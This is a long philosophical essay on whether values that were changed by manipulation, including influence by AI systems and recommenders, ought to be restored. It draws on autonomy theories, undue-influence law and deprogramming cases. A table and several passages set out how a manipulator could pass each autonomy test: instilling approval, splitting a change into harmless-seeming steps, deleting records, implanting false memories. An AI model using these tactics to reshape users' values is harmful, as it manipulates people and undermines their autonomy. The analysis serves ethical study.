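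Dworkin gives Margo's earlier wishes authority because she has lost the ability to replace them with new ones. He accepts that a competent person's new decision overrides an earlier one. A resident of the town without a grid can explain at length how she wants to live and why, so by his reasoning her present view should normally prevail, even though the fact that someone else changed her might seem to strengthen the case for her earlier wishes.

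His approach would support restoration if the manipulation had damaged her ability to form such a view, and not only changed the view itself. The two are hard to tell apart even in dementia. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, not merely desire them, well after they have lost track of their life as a whole. If she is right, an outsider should be slow to conclude that someone who values the wrong things has lost the ability to value.

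### Why a contented person may not have been harmed

The argument for leaving such people alone is stronger than it first appears. Suppose a covert campaign leads a woman to leave a career in the city for a farming community. Five years later she is healthy, has close friends, and can leave whenever she likes. A journalist gives her a full account of how the campaign worked. She reads it all, thinks it over for some months, and says she is glad the campaign happened.

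It is hard to say whom the campaign has harmed. The woman lives on the farm and has what she wants. She no longer wants a career, so nobody is disappointed that she doesn't have one. She approves of the change, and her approval is well informed. Philosophers call this kind of approval later endorsement.

Her critics also can't object merely that somebody else shaped her values, since parents, teachers and friends shape everyone's. Pettigrew notes that many liberals conclude from this that people don't need to be the sole authors of their ends. On the view he takes from Gerald Dworkin (not the Dworkin who wrote about Margo), autonomy requires people to endorse their ends after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them. The woman on the farm has done this. Pettigrew thinks that nudging someone into an end they later endorse in this way does not violate their autonomy.

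Earlier values can also be worse than later ones. Some Germans who learned antisemitism at school in the 1930s later gave it up. Their schoolday values would count this as corruption, but nobody should want those values back. Emigrants and new parents often change their values too, and no one proposes to restore the old ones. Anyone who wants to restore the earlier values of the woman on the farm would have to explain why her case is different, when her own judgement, her health and her friendships all suggest that her life is going well.

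### What later endorsement leaves out

One reply is that later endorsement supports too many conclusions. If someone restored the woman to her career, she might soon be glad of that too. If her approval now justifies the campaign, her approval then would also justify the restoration. People who think she should be left alone therefore have to rely on her present objection to being restored. But she would also have objected to the campaign beforehand, and if her objection counts against restoration, it should count against the campaign too.

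A defender of the no-harm view can answer that an objection matters only while somebody holds it. The campaign would then have been wrong when it happened, but nothing would remain to put right. This position is consistent, but it favours the most thorough manipulation, as does measuring harm by what people would pay to reverse it.

Another reply is that people can endorse a life and still be worse off in it. The unhappy parent prefers his life with a child to any alternative, although he values it at 12 and could have had a life he valued at 120. A manipulated person might likewise defend her new life while getting less from it than from her old one. This reply requires comparing scores from different times, which Carroll and colleagues warn may not be meaningful, though evidence such as poor sleep or lost friendships could support the comparison. The reply doesn't apply to someone who really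 is flourishing, like the woman on the farm.

Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) describes a harm that its victim can't regret. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the condition of a contented infant. He doesn't mind, but most people would agree that something terrible has happened to him. The example shows that contentment does not rule out harm. It is less useful for judging the case of a woman who can still read, argue and change her mind, because her aims have changed but she hasn't lost abilities as Nagel's patient has.

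The no-harm view also applies only to the person whose values changed. If the residents of a town take down their power lines, they harm their children and the patients in their hospital, who may never have agreed to it. Outsiders can act on behalf of the children and patients without deciding whether the residents are worse off.

Finally, an act can be wrong even if it leaves no individual worse off. Pettigrew objects to governments nudging people into ends they have not set for themselves, and compares such nudging to mandatory party propaganda in schools. He objects to a powerful actor shaping citizens' preferences, even if they later endorse the result. The same objection applies to an AI system that shapes the values of millions of people, or to the company that runs it.

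These replies give stronger grounds for condemning the attack than for undoing it. Before the attack, the person has only one set of values, and the change goes against it. Afterwards, undoing the change means overriding the present wishes of someone who may be competent and content. Preventing manipulation is therefore much easier to justify than reversing it, which is a reason to put more effort into prevention than one would for ordinary damage.

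### Showing people both sets of values

A helper might show someone both their earlier and later values and leave the choice to them. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) considers AI advisers that aim to help users live by their own values. Such an adviser can "drop anchor" and hold users to the values they started with, but this would treat every change of mind as a lapse. It can also "chase the horizon" and follow whatever values users have now, however much those values have changed.

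Lang recommends that the adviser reason with the user instead. When someone's present choices conflict with what they used to say they valued, the adviser should point this out and help them work out whether they have lapsed or really changed their mind. The user takes part in the decision, and the adviser does not accept a radical change without a good reason.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also moves away from asking whose values should win. It proposes regulating how AI systems influence the development of preferences, so that changes remain coherent, well grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. It also separates preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. This could help a restorer look for a layer that the influence left unchanged, where the person may still object to being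 deceived.

Both proposals depend on the person's willingness to take part. They would probably help a user whose values have changed without her noticing, since being reminded of her earlier values is little burden to her. They would help less with someone who has learned to distrust anyone who mentions her former life, and they could do harm if the adviser is the system that changed her. Even a willing person would need a basis for choosing between her earlier and later values when they conflict at every level, and she cannot use either set to choose without assuming that it is the right one.

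## When the way a value was acquired discredits it

Someone whose earlier and later values conflict at every level can still ask how she acquired each of them. How they acquired their values might also distinguish Bob the conspiracy theorist from Diana on her sofa, who had identical scores. On this view, a value that came about in the wrong way lacks authority, however content its holder is. A value has authority if it counts in deciding what would be good for its holder, so that other people have to respect it when they deal with her.

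Philosophers usually discuss this under the heading of autonomy, since an autonomous person's motives have to be her own. They disagree about what makes a motive one's own, and their tests give different results for these three people:

- **Beth** is a university teacher with many interests. She wakes up one day caring about little except her work, because her dean has hired specialists to alter her values in secret.
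- **Ruth** grew up in a sect that allowed no outside books or visitors. At thirty, she puts obedience to its elders above everything else.
- **Tom** was an army officer. He spent a winter arguing about war with a Quaker colleague, read the best replies he could find, and became a pacifist.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. He gives special weight to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that makes her act.

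He compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes he didn't act on his craving. The willing addict couldn't stop if he tried, but he is glad of the craving and wants to act on it, so he has made it his own. Some people in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want an AI companion more while liking it less, and they resemble the unwilling addict.

Tom and Ruth both satisfy Frankfurt's account, because Tom wants his pacifism to guide him and Ruth wants to be obedient. Beth satisfies it too, because the specialists gave her both a devotion to work and a wish to be devoted to it. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life From Legacy*, calls the account "structuralist" because it depends only on how a person's desires fit together when she acts. A manipulator who can arrange someone's desires can therefore make them fit together in the way the account requires.

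The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza object that, on such an account, any process could produce the approval, including brainwashing. According to Talbert's *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (2009), Frankfurt accepts this consequence and holds that someone with the right attitude to the desires that move her is responsible for what she does, even if others have altered her mind by the most invasive means.

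Appealing to approval also leads to a regress. If Beth's devotion to work is hers because she approves of it, one can ask what makes the approval hers, and a third-order desire only raises the same question about that desire. Requiring all her desires to fit together doesn't help either, because brainwashers could give someone a coherent set of desires that lasts her whole life, as Christman (1991) notes in *Autonomy and Personal History*.

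### Whether she would have resisted

John Christman's answer was to look at how the desire developed. By his 1991 test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if three conditions hold:

1. She did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
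3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Beth fails the test because she would have stopped the specialists if she had woken during the night and understood what they were doing. Her contentment the next morning doesn't change that. Tom passes because he followed every step of his own conversion and could have ended it by changing the subject.

Ruth is harder to judge. At five she had no settled view from which to resist, and she may never have wanted to. If the elders punished questions, condition 2 rules her out. But many ordinary parents discourage some questions, and the test doesn't specify exactly when discouragement becomes inhibition.

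Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, points out a gap in condition 3. The condition covers only a person's reflection on how her desire arose, so she could acquire a desire while sane and still count as autonomous after losing her reason. Christman told Mele privately that he wanted to require present rationality too.

In 2009 Christman published a revised test, which Quante (2012) quotes in *Autonomous by default*. The person must be able to act on the value and reflect critically on it. It must also be true that she would not feel alienated from the value if she reflected on it at length, in various conditions, without distortion, and with an accurate account of how she acquired it. Alienation here means feeling and judging that the value has no acceptable place in her life story.

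This revision moves the decision from the person undergoing the change to the person who emerged from it. The woman on the farm, who read the journalist's account of the campaign and was glad of it, passes the 2009 test. She would probably fail the 1991 test, since people who notice a covert campaign to change their lives tend to resist it. Beth might also pass the 2009 test if the specialists had taught her to admire their methods.

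Quante argues that "alienation" is also ambiguous. If any inner reservation counts as alienation, hardly anyone is autonomous. If alienation has to be deep, the test excludes only people who can't present a minimally settled sense of themselves to others. But successful manipulation might leave its victims unusually settled, so the requirement that nothing distorts their reflection would have to exclude them, and somebody has to apply that requirement without relying on the victims' approval. Christman had himself raised a similar problem in 1991 against Robert Young, another philosopher of autonomy. He wrote that conditioning could be so thorough that people would identify with their desires even after learning where those desires came from.

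### Ann, Beth and the bypassing of judgement

Mele introduced Beth and her colleague Ann in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is the hardest-working philosopher in the department, and she developed her devotion to philosophy over many years by her own efforts. The dean wants Beth to work as hard, so his specialists study Ann and give Beth matching values. The two women now want the same things and approve of them equally. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth isn't. If he is right, the difference must lie in their histories.

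Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, tells a version in which Beth is a student. After the secret procedure, she is surprised to find that she wants to skip a camping trip and study. She weighs the reasons on both sides and stays home to study. She deliberates properly, but the procedure interfered with the values she deliberates from.

Mele's explanation is that the specialists bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists these as the capacities to assess, endorse and sustain one's values. Mele adds two conditions, that she can't practically get rid of the new values and that she didn't arrange the procedure herself. The second condition excludes cases like that of a smoker who pays a hypnotist to bypass his judgement and remove his craving.

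The manipulation is wrong even when the new values are good. In an interview with the Social Trends Institute, Mele describes two fathers, George and Manny, who make the same decision out of the same concern for their children. Manny cared little about his daughter until alien scientists replaced his values overnight with copies of George's. Mele thinks George deserves credit for the decision and Manny doesn't.

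Tom passes Mele's test because his colleague gave him reasons and left him to assess them. The elders could hardly have bypassed capacities that Ruth hadn't yet developed, so her case would depend on whether they stunted those capacities as she grew, and whether she could give up her obedience now.

Much of this debate is about blame rather than authority. Talbert discusses another of Mele's cases, in which manipulators turn a woman, also called Beth, into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then injures someone out of malice, her victim can reasonably blame her, because the ill will is real wherever it came from. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* takes the middle position that such a reversal might reduce her blame without removing it. One can accept either view and still deny that anyone should respect her new cruelty as part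 of what is good for her.

### Preferences that adapt to bad conditions

Some values form because a person lacks options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The fox adjusts his wants to what he can have, through a process he doesn't notice or control, which Elster calls adaptive preference formation. Elster distinguishes this from deliberate efforts to want less, such as a Stoic's, and from learning. Someone who has tried both town and country life and settled on the town has learned something, so her preference should survive when both are open to her. If a preference disappears as soon as the missing option returns, it was probably adaptive. The man in the commune who stopped wanting the life he thought he couldn't have is a likely example.

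One could apply this test to Ruth by offering her a flat, a job and some friends outside the sect. If she leaves within a month, her devotion probably depended on having nowhere to go. If she stays, the result means less than it seems to, because she has no experience of what she is turning down, like the Beijing students before the quizzes. Tom and Beth both pass the test. Nobody took away Beth's other options, so a test for adaptation will not detect what happened to her.

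The philosopher Serene Khader takes a different approach in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). Her cases include women who eat too little so that others in the family can have more. She doesn't assume that such women lack autonomy. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that did not support flourishing, and the person would probably change it after scrutiny and under better conditions.

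Khader's definition includes a standard of flourishing, so a value doesn't pass just because its holder is content. If the sect denied Ruth schooling and medical care, her acceptance of this is suspect however sincerely she defends it. Beth is well fed and does work that many people would envy, so she passes, as does Tom. But somebody has to decide what flourishing requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) raises a related worry, that theories restricting which lives people can autonomously choose may count only lives that the theorist finds acceptable. Khader responds by working the question out with the people concerned, which limits this danger but requires their cooperation.

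### Being able to stop the process

AI safety researcher Nora Ammann applied the question of origins to AI. Her workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that human values can change, legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence how they change. Developers should therefore avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

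For Ammann, legitimacy is about how a change comes about and not whether the new value is good. Her provisional criterion is how far the person determines the process herself, including whether she can slow, halt or redirect it. She illustrates this with three people who all come to love jazz:

- Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, so he keeps going to concerts until he can hear it. He could stop at any time.
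- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it.
- Finley had no opinion of jazz until a recommender system served up video after video about it. Within weeks Finley is obsessed.

Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not. Finley's is in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but the company's commercial interests drove the process, and compulsive viewing may have made it harder to stop.

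Tom easily meets Ammann's criterion and Beth fails it. Ruth had little control over her upbringing, but the same is true of every small child, and Ammann says the account still needs testing on parenting and education. The criterion is practical in that an auditor can apply it while the influence is still going on, by checking whether users who try to reduce the influence succeed.

### Which tests an attacker could pass

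| Test | Beth | Ruth | Tom | How an attacker could obtain a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: she wants the value to move her | Pass | Pass | Pass | Instil the approval along with the value |
| Christman, 1991: she would not have resisted the process | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Divide the change into steps that each seem harmless |
| Christman, 2009: she would not reject the value on reflection | Unclear | Unclear | Pass | Instil approval of the process too |
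| Mele: nobody bypassed her judgement | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Persuade her with false or one-sided evidence |
| Elster: the value survives when options return | Pass | Depends on what she does | Pass | Leave the options open but make them repellent |
| Khader: the value fits basic flourishing | Pass | Fail if the sect deprives her | Pass | Keep victims healthy and comfortable |
| Ammann: she could steer or stop the process | Fail | Mostly fail | Pass | Offer choices that all lead the same way |

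An attacker can pass Frankfurt's test, and probably Christman's 2009 test, by manufacturing the approval that these tests require. The other tests are harder to pass because approval after the fact doesn't settle them. To pass Christman's 1991 test, for example, the attacker has to design the influence so that a watchful victim would have allowed it, which is sometimes possible. A woman who saw only that a chatbot was recommending one more article would not object, though she would if she saw the plan for the whole year. Anyone applying the test should therefore assume that she sees the plan as well as the steps.

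Tests based on history also depend on records. An attacker can't change how a victim acquired a value, but he can delete the logs or give her a false memory of long private reflection.

Tom's case may become less clear as persuaders improve. *New circumstances, new values?* observes that people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation but generally object to brainwashing, and considers what happens if a conversation can have the same effect as brainwashing. No human can overwhelm most other people in ten minutes. If an AI system could, the fact that everything it said was polite and accurate would not show that the listener's judgement had played any real part. We would also need to know whether she could have reached a different conclusion, for instance by seeing how she responds to an equally skilled case for the other side.

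### The objection that nobody chooses the causes of their values

Everyone's values depend partly on things they did not choose, such as their parents, their first language and the century they were born in. Tom became a pacifist partly because the army happened to give him a Quaker colleague. If unchosen causes discredit a value, they discredit every value, including the earlier ones that someone hopes to restore in a victim of manipulation.

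Philosophers have a sharper version, called a manipulation argument. De Marco describes the usual form, in which someone in a deterministic world (one where earlier events fix everything that happens) acts after being manipulated without her knowledge, for example by brain surgery on her values. She meets the standard conditions for responsibility but doesn't seem responsible. Proponents then argue that ordinary people in such a world are no different, since natural causes fixed their values as completely as the surgeon fixed hers.

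Christman agrees that no person is self-made, and none of the tests requires uncaused values. Most of them depend on how the causes worked. Tom's colleague could influence him only by giving him reasons he was able to reject, whereas nothing Beth thought could have affected the outcome. *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, by the philosopher Chandra Sripada, sets out two explanations of why manipulated people seem unfree. They may lack ultimate control over their actions, or manipulation may have damaged their psychological capacities. The first explanation would also apply to everyone in a deterministic world, but the second would not count against ordinary upbringing, which usually builds those capacities.

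*The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) similarly argues that teaching in schools develops the capacity for open-minded deliberation that people use to judge that teaching. A teacher also can't avoid influencing pupils by doing nothing, since a classroom with bare walls shapes them too.

Another reply concerns who is in control. Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and indoctrination*, argues that indoctrination violates a freedom he calls social autonomy, and that this also explains the more fanciful cases of manipulation. Having one's mind controlled by another person is different from being affected by an impersonal force such as the weather. His account helps explain why the dean wronged Beth. It explains less well why her new values lack authority, because a head injury could have changed them in the same way without anyone wronging her. It would also be hard to apply to a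 recommender system that changes people without anyone intending it.

One can also deny that a value needs a perfect history. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal of complete authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. Quante proposes that we treat people as autonomous unless there is a specific reason for doubt. Someone's dean having hired people to alter her brain would be such a reason, but merely having been raised by parents would not.

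Together these replies answer the general objection and settle Beth's case, but not Ruth's. Her upbringing gave her the capacity to judge and may also have distorted it, and she has no earlier adult values to compare with her current ones.

### From a wrongful origin to a right to reverse

Even if everyone agrees that Beth's devotion to work came about wrongfully and has no authority, it doesn't follow that her friends may remove it. A couple might marry because a mutual friend forged their love letters, learn the truth twenty years later, and decide to stay together. The forgery was wrong, but it would be absurd for the friend's brother to break up the marriage to correct it.

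A wrongful origin justifies some responses. Beth's friends may tell her what happened, the university may dismiss the dean, and the police may stop the specialists from doing it again. But an argument for changing Beth's values requires at least four further premises.

The first is that the method of removing the value is acceptable. Beth's friends could show her the evidence, argue with her and invite her camping, or they could drug her coffee. The argument from wrongful origin doesn't by itself distinguish between these methods, since each is a way of removing a value that ought not to be there. Sripada's question also matters here, because if the manipulation damaged Beth's capacity to judge, the proper treatment is to repair that capacity, and she might then use it to keep the new values.

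Reversal must also be compatible with the commitments she has made since. Ten years on, Beth may have written three books, taken on students who depend on her and married a colleague who loves her as she is now. She, not the specialists, chose these commitments, using her own intelligence but starting from values that weren't hers. Removing the devotion could wreck them. Earlier commitments count as well, such as those to the friends she dropped, but the longer the delay, the more likely the later ones are to outweigh them. An attacker can therefore gain from delay, but that doesn't justify ignoring the students who depend on her.

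The requirement that whoever judges the case be reliable enough may be the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a panel reviews 1,000 people whose families say that someone manipulated them into new values. It correctly identifies 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. If 50 of the 1,000 are real cases, the panel flags 45 of them along with 95 people who simply changed their minds, so about two-thirds of its findings are wrong. If 500 are real cases, it flags 450 of them and 50 other people, so only a tenth of its findings are wrong. The same panel could therefore be useful after a known attack, when real cases are more common, but dangerous in ordinary times.

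Those figures apply only to honest mistakes. Tom's father, a retired general, may sincerely believe that the Quaker brainwashed his son, and a government that dislikes pacifists has an even stronger motive to believe it. Quante warns that an overly demanding theory of autonomy both leads to intrusive paternalism and provides a philosophical justification for it.

The last premise is that Beth's present refusal doesn't settle the matter. Her refusal still carries weight, though, because it relies on a value that is fully her own. Beth objected to strangers interfering with her brain long before the dean hired any, and she is acting on that objection when she refuses to let her friends hire others. She can hold this value autonomously even though other values were implanted in her, since people can lack autonomy in one respect and have it in general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes of smokers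 who can't control their habit.

If the attack had replaced nearly all her values, this defence of her refusal would be weaker. But she would still be a person who could be frightened and hurt, and anyone who wanted to treat her by force would need some other justification, such as serious danger to her children.

### Why covert restoration fails the same tests

In *Manipulated Agents* (2019), Mele imagines neuroscientists who erase a kind woman's values and replace them with a murderer's. She kills someone, and they restore her old values at the end of the day. Mele uses the case to ask whether she is responsible for the killing, but the second operation raises a separate question because it bypasses her judgement exactly as the first one did.

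Suppose Beth's sister hires specialists to restore Beth's old interests by the same method. The procedure fails Christman's 1991 test because Beth, as she now is, would resist if she woke during it. It fails Mele's test because it bypasses her capacities, and Ammann's because she can't stop it. It passes Frankfurt's test because the restored Beth will be glad to have her old interests back, but the dean's procedure passed that test too. Anyone who condemns the dean because of his method has to condemn the sister for the same reason.

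The sister has a good reply, which is that the dean gave Beth values copied from someone else, whereas she is returning values that Beth developed herself. This difference does seem to matter once the procedure is over. The restored Beth could reasonably regard her love of camping as her own, because she originally acquired it properly. But even if the restored values have authority, it doesn't follow that the sister has a right to restore them in secret. Her reply also depends on her being right about what Beth used to value, and Beth can't correct her if the restoration is secret.

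Prior consent is an exception. Christman points out that for any way of forming preferences, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her preferences that way. If Beth had asked her sister in advance to reverse any such attack, by stealth if necessary, the restoration would be partly Beth's own doing, just as the change in the smoker who hired the hypnotist was partly the smoker's. It would still conflict with her present wishes, as the Russian nobleman's document conflicted with his later wishes.

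Without such a request, restoration has to be done openly and Beth has to be able to stop it, which means accepting that it may fail. Her friends can show her the specialists' notes and take her camping for a week, and she may still go back to her desk on Monday. Ammann accepts a similar drawback when she says her criterion would rule out pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the people affected had a way to back out. The same restriction protects Tom, whose father might otherwise have Tom's pacifism removed and call it a cure.

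## Restoring individuals: courts, families and doctors

Judges, parents and doctors have had to decide what to do about people who seemed altered and did not ask for help. Money is the easiest thing to restore because a court can return it without changing what anyone believes.

### A sister who waited six years

English courts can undo a gift or contract for undue influence if the person who made it was not exercising a free and independent will. The leading case on religious influence is *Allcard v Skinner*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1887. Allen's "Allcard v Skinner" (2022) traces the case's history.

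Miss Allcard was 26 when her priest introduced her to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood in London. Her wealthy father had recently died and left her property. She joined, promised poverty and obedience, and gave large sums of money and railway stock to the mother superior, Miss Skinner. She said several times that she wanted to leave, but Miss Skinner told her she had joined for life. She left in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 she sued to recover gifts worth £10,171, well over a million pounds today.

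Miss Skinner had not spent the money on herself, and the appeal judges found no fraud or pressure. But they held that Miss Allcard did not need to prove either. In some relationships, including between a religious superior and a follower, a court presumes that a large gift resulted from influence. The recipient must then show that the giver acted independently, usually by showing that the giver had outside advice. Miss Skinner could not show this because the sisterhood's rules stopped members from seeking such advice without her consent.

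The trial judge had decided the other way because Miss Allcard knew the rules when she joined and her brother, a barrister, had advised her. On appeal, Lord Justice Bowen said the court should look at her condition when she made each gift, because a person can enter a relationship freely and lose her independence later.

She still lost, because time starts to count against a claimant once the influence has ended, and she sued six years after leaving the sisterhood. Two of the three judges thought that she had known enough by then to claim and had in effect chosen to let the gifts stand. But The Spectator reported in February 1887 that her first Catholic director had dissuaded her from asking for the money back. Courts presume influence in the kind of relationship a priest has with a recent convert he directs. He may therefore have been partly responsible for the delay that the judges treated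 as her own decision.

Nobody else could have sued while she was content. The law lets the gift stand unless the giver chooses to undo it, and she may prefer to confirm it once she is free of the influence. A brother who sued on his own behalf would take that choice from her. The exception is that people with legal authority to act for the giver can sue. In *Evans v Lloyd* (2013), a judgment published by The National Archives, relatives administering a dead man's estate tried to undo his gifts of farmland, but the judge rejected their claim.

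The doctrine of undue influence therefore works best for victims who have already changed their minds, because contented members don't sue. Allen counts six religious cases that Australian state and territory courts have decided since 2000, and the person challenging the gift won all of them. In one, a Hare Krishna follower recovered her family home even though the community had warned her that the gift was too large.

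### Parents who asked for custody

In 1977 the parents of five young members of the Unification Church asked a San Francisco court to make them temporary conservators, which would let them decide where their children lived. All five children were over 21 and objected. The conservatorship statute covered any adult likely to be "deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons", a phrase that dated from an 1891 law whose main purpose was to protect property.

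*Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), a California Court of Appeal decision, describes a hearing that lasted more than two weeks. The parents' psychiatrist had interviewed each member for little more than an hour. He reported fixed smiles, small vocabularies and poor memories of childhood, which he attributed to "coercive persuasion", the technical name for brainwashing. His colleague, a psychologist, thought the members' drawings looked like those of former prisoners of war. Neither found a condition listed in the standard diagnostic manual. The members' own psychiatrist answered that without drugs, hypnosis, captivity or some greater fear, coercive persuasion was a speculative theory, and that what the parents described usually goes with religious devotion. Another psychologist gave the members three tests and found nothing wrong.

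The judge gave the parents custody for 30 days. He said he could see a parent's love for a child and did not have to look beyond that.

Four days later the appeal court barred the parents from using anyone to change the members' religious beliefs while it considered the case. The members' lawyers soon complained that the parents were breaking this order. Within 18 days of the original ruling, three of the five had dropped their objections and dismissed their lawyers. When the first did so, the lawyers said they could not find out whether she had acted freely. She later published a book with her mother about her years in the church and leaving it.

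For the two who still objected, the appeal court set the orders aside on three grounds:

1. The statute was too vague. One can measure a loss of property, but there is no agreed truth against which to measure deception about religion, and everyone meets artful and designing persons constantly.
2. The evidence did not justify custody. The state could force treatment only on people so disabled that they could not feed, clothe or house themselves, and only with the safeguards of mental health law. To do less, the court wrote, would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control".
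3. The orders violated religious freedom. To decide whether faith or coercion had changed the members' lives, a court would have to investigate the faith.

The court accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the experts' theory, and that the experts' testimony, if believed, supported the trial judge. It did not find that the church's influence was harmless. In a footnote, it remarked that coercive persuasion and hasty legal action can both take away a person's beliefs. Under the ruling, a family cannot get custody of an adult who can look after herself just by proving that she was influenced.

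### Deprogramming and what counted as success

Some families did not go to court. Ted Patrick, who had no professional training in psychology, began in the early 1970s to remove people from religious groups and argue with them until they gave up their new beliefs. He called this deprogramming. Relatives usually hired the deprogrammer, and he or his helpers held many adults in a house or motel room for days.

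The available figures on deprogramming outcomes are of uncertain quality. The sociologist David Bromley (1988) examined nearly 400 deprogrammings of Unification Church members and found that a little under two-thirds had ended with the person leaving. In a 1984 survey of parents by the psychologist Michael Langone, 37 per cent of 62 deprogrammings had failed. Neither study had a comparison group, and most people who joined the Unification Church left within a few years anyway, so the figures can't show how many deprogrammed members would otherwise have stayed.

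Deprogramming also seems to have changed how people explained their past. Trudy Solomon (1981) surveyed 100 former members of the Unification Church and found that those with more exposure to deprogrammers were more likely to say the church had brainwashed them. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left such movements on their own, and only four said they had been brainwashed. People who needed deprogramming may have been under stronger influence to begin with. But deprogrammers taught them the brainwashing theory as part of the method, so their later agreement with it is weak evidence that it was true.

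One court nevertheless gave weight to assent given after force. In *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980), a woman of 21 sued over her deprogramming from a group called The Way. Her father had taken her to a house where she resisted for about three days. For the next 13 days she seemed willing to stay, went roller-skating, and flew to Ohio with a former member of the group. She then returned to The Way and her fiancé. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that parents who reasonably believe that a cult has impaired their adult child's judgement are not liable for false imprisonment if the child at some point assents. This rule gives a restorer a reason to continue until the person agrees.

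The case of Jason Scott shows that such agreement may be feigned. His mother, Kathy Tonkin, had left a Pentecostal church in Washington state, but her three eldest sons would not. A volunteer for the Cult Awareness Network, a national charity, referred her to the deprogrammer Rick Ross. Ross persuaded the two younger boys, which was lawful because they were minors in their mother's care. Scott was 18. Phoenix New Times' *Cult Expert Must Pay* describes how three men handcuffed him, taped his mouth and drove him to a rented beach house. The Ninth Circuit's *Scott v. Ross* (1998) recounts that they held him for five days while Ross argued against the church's teachings. Scott pretended to be convinced, then escaped.

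A criminal jury acquitted Ross, but a civil jury awarded Scott $875,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. The network owed just under $1.1 million of this, although none of its paid staff had arranged the abduction. It went bankrupt, and a group that included Scientologists bought its name and telephone number. When the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, Judge Alex Kozinski, joined by six colleagues, wrote in dissent that the judgment had silenced the network's message as well as punishing an abduction. The network's lawful work, such as warning the public about religious groups, also stopped.

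Scott later left the church, according to Phoenix New Times. *The Crisis of the U.S. Anti-Cult Movement* (1999), from CESNUR, a research centre hostile to that movement, reports that he changed his mind about the deprogramming several times. He eventually settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's professional services. If a court had used Scott's latest opinion to decide whether the abduction was justified, its ruling would have depended on when it asked him.

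Former members have also sued the groups that recruited them. In 1988 the California Supreme Court allowed David Molko and Tracy Leal to take the Unification Church to trial. The Los Angeles Times' *Groups Debate Impact of ‘Moonie’ Court Ruling on Mainline Religions* explains their claim that recruiters denied belonging to the church and then used mind-control techniques on them. Their suit challenged deceptive recruitment rather than religious belief. But both sued only after going through deprogramming that neither had asked for.

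Dick Anthony, a psychologist who studied new religions, proposed voluntary counselling as a gentler alternative. It would cover both the group and the member's reasons for joining it, without pressing either side's ideology. Many former deprogrammers also moved towards voluntary methods, which a member who does not want to talk can decline.

### Whether later thanks justify treatment

Doctors have more power than parents to treat adults who refuse, and one defence of that power depends on what the patient will say afterwards. Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law at Harvard, set it out in *Mental Health and Law* (1975) and called it the "thank you" theory. He would allow compulsory treatment only if all five of these conditions hold:

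1. The patient has a reliable diagnosis of severe mental illness.
2. Without treatment, the near future holds major distress.
3. An effective treatment is available.
4. The illness impairs the patient's ability to decide about treatment.
5. A reasonable person would accept the treatment.

Stone expected that a recovered patient would be grateful if the five conditions held. The conditions are supposed to justify acting on that prediction.

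Anorexia nervosa is a good test case because it can change what a patient values. For *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (2006), Tan and colleagues interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21. Most did well on a standard test of their ability to understand and reason about treatment, yet some ranked thinness above almost everything else. One did not want to die, but losing weight mattered more to her. More information about the risk of death would not necessarily have changed her decision.

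Guarda and colleagues (2007), in *Perceived coercion and change in perceived need for admission in patients hospitalized for eating disorders*, asked 139 patients on arrival whether they needed to be in hospital. Forty-six said they did not. Two weeks later, 20 of the 46 (43 per cent) said they had needed admission after all.

These answers support compulsion less strongly than they may seem to. A patient can sign herself in because her parents insist, and that kind of perceived pressure differs from legal detention. Patients can also admit that they needed hospital without being thankful for it. Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed general psychiatric patients at admission and again some weeks after discharge. Of those who had first denied needing hospital, 52 per cent later said they had needed it. But patients who had felt coerced still believed they had been, and did not seem grateful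 even if they now accepted the need.

Guarda's patients were also still on the ward, where agreeing with the staff may bring privileges or an earlier discharge. Scott had a similar reason to agree with Ross. Treatment may produce sincere approval even if it was wrong, as the Solomon survey suggests deprogramming could.

Gratitude is evidence only to the extent that right treatment produces it more often than wrong treatment does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer begins with a 0.5 chance that treating a patient was right, and that rightly treated patients give thanks 80 per cent of the time. If wrongly treated patients do so only 10 per cent of the time, her thanks raise the chance to

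(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89.

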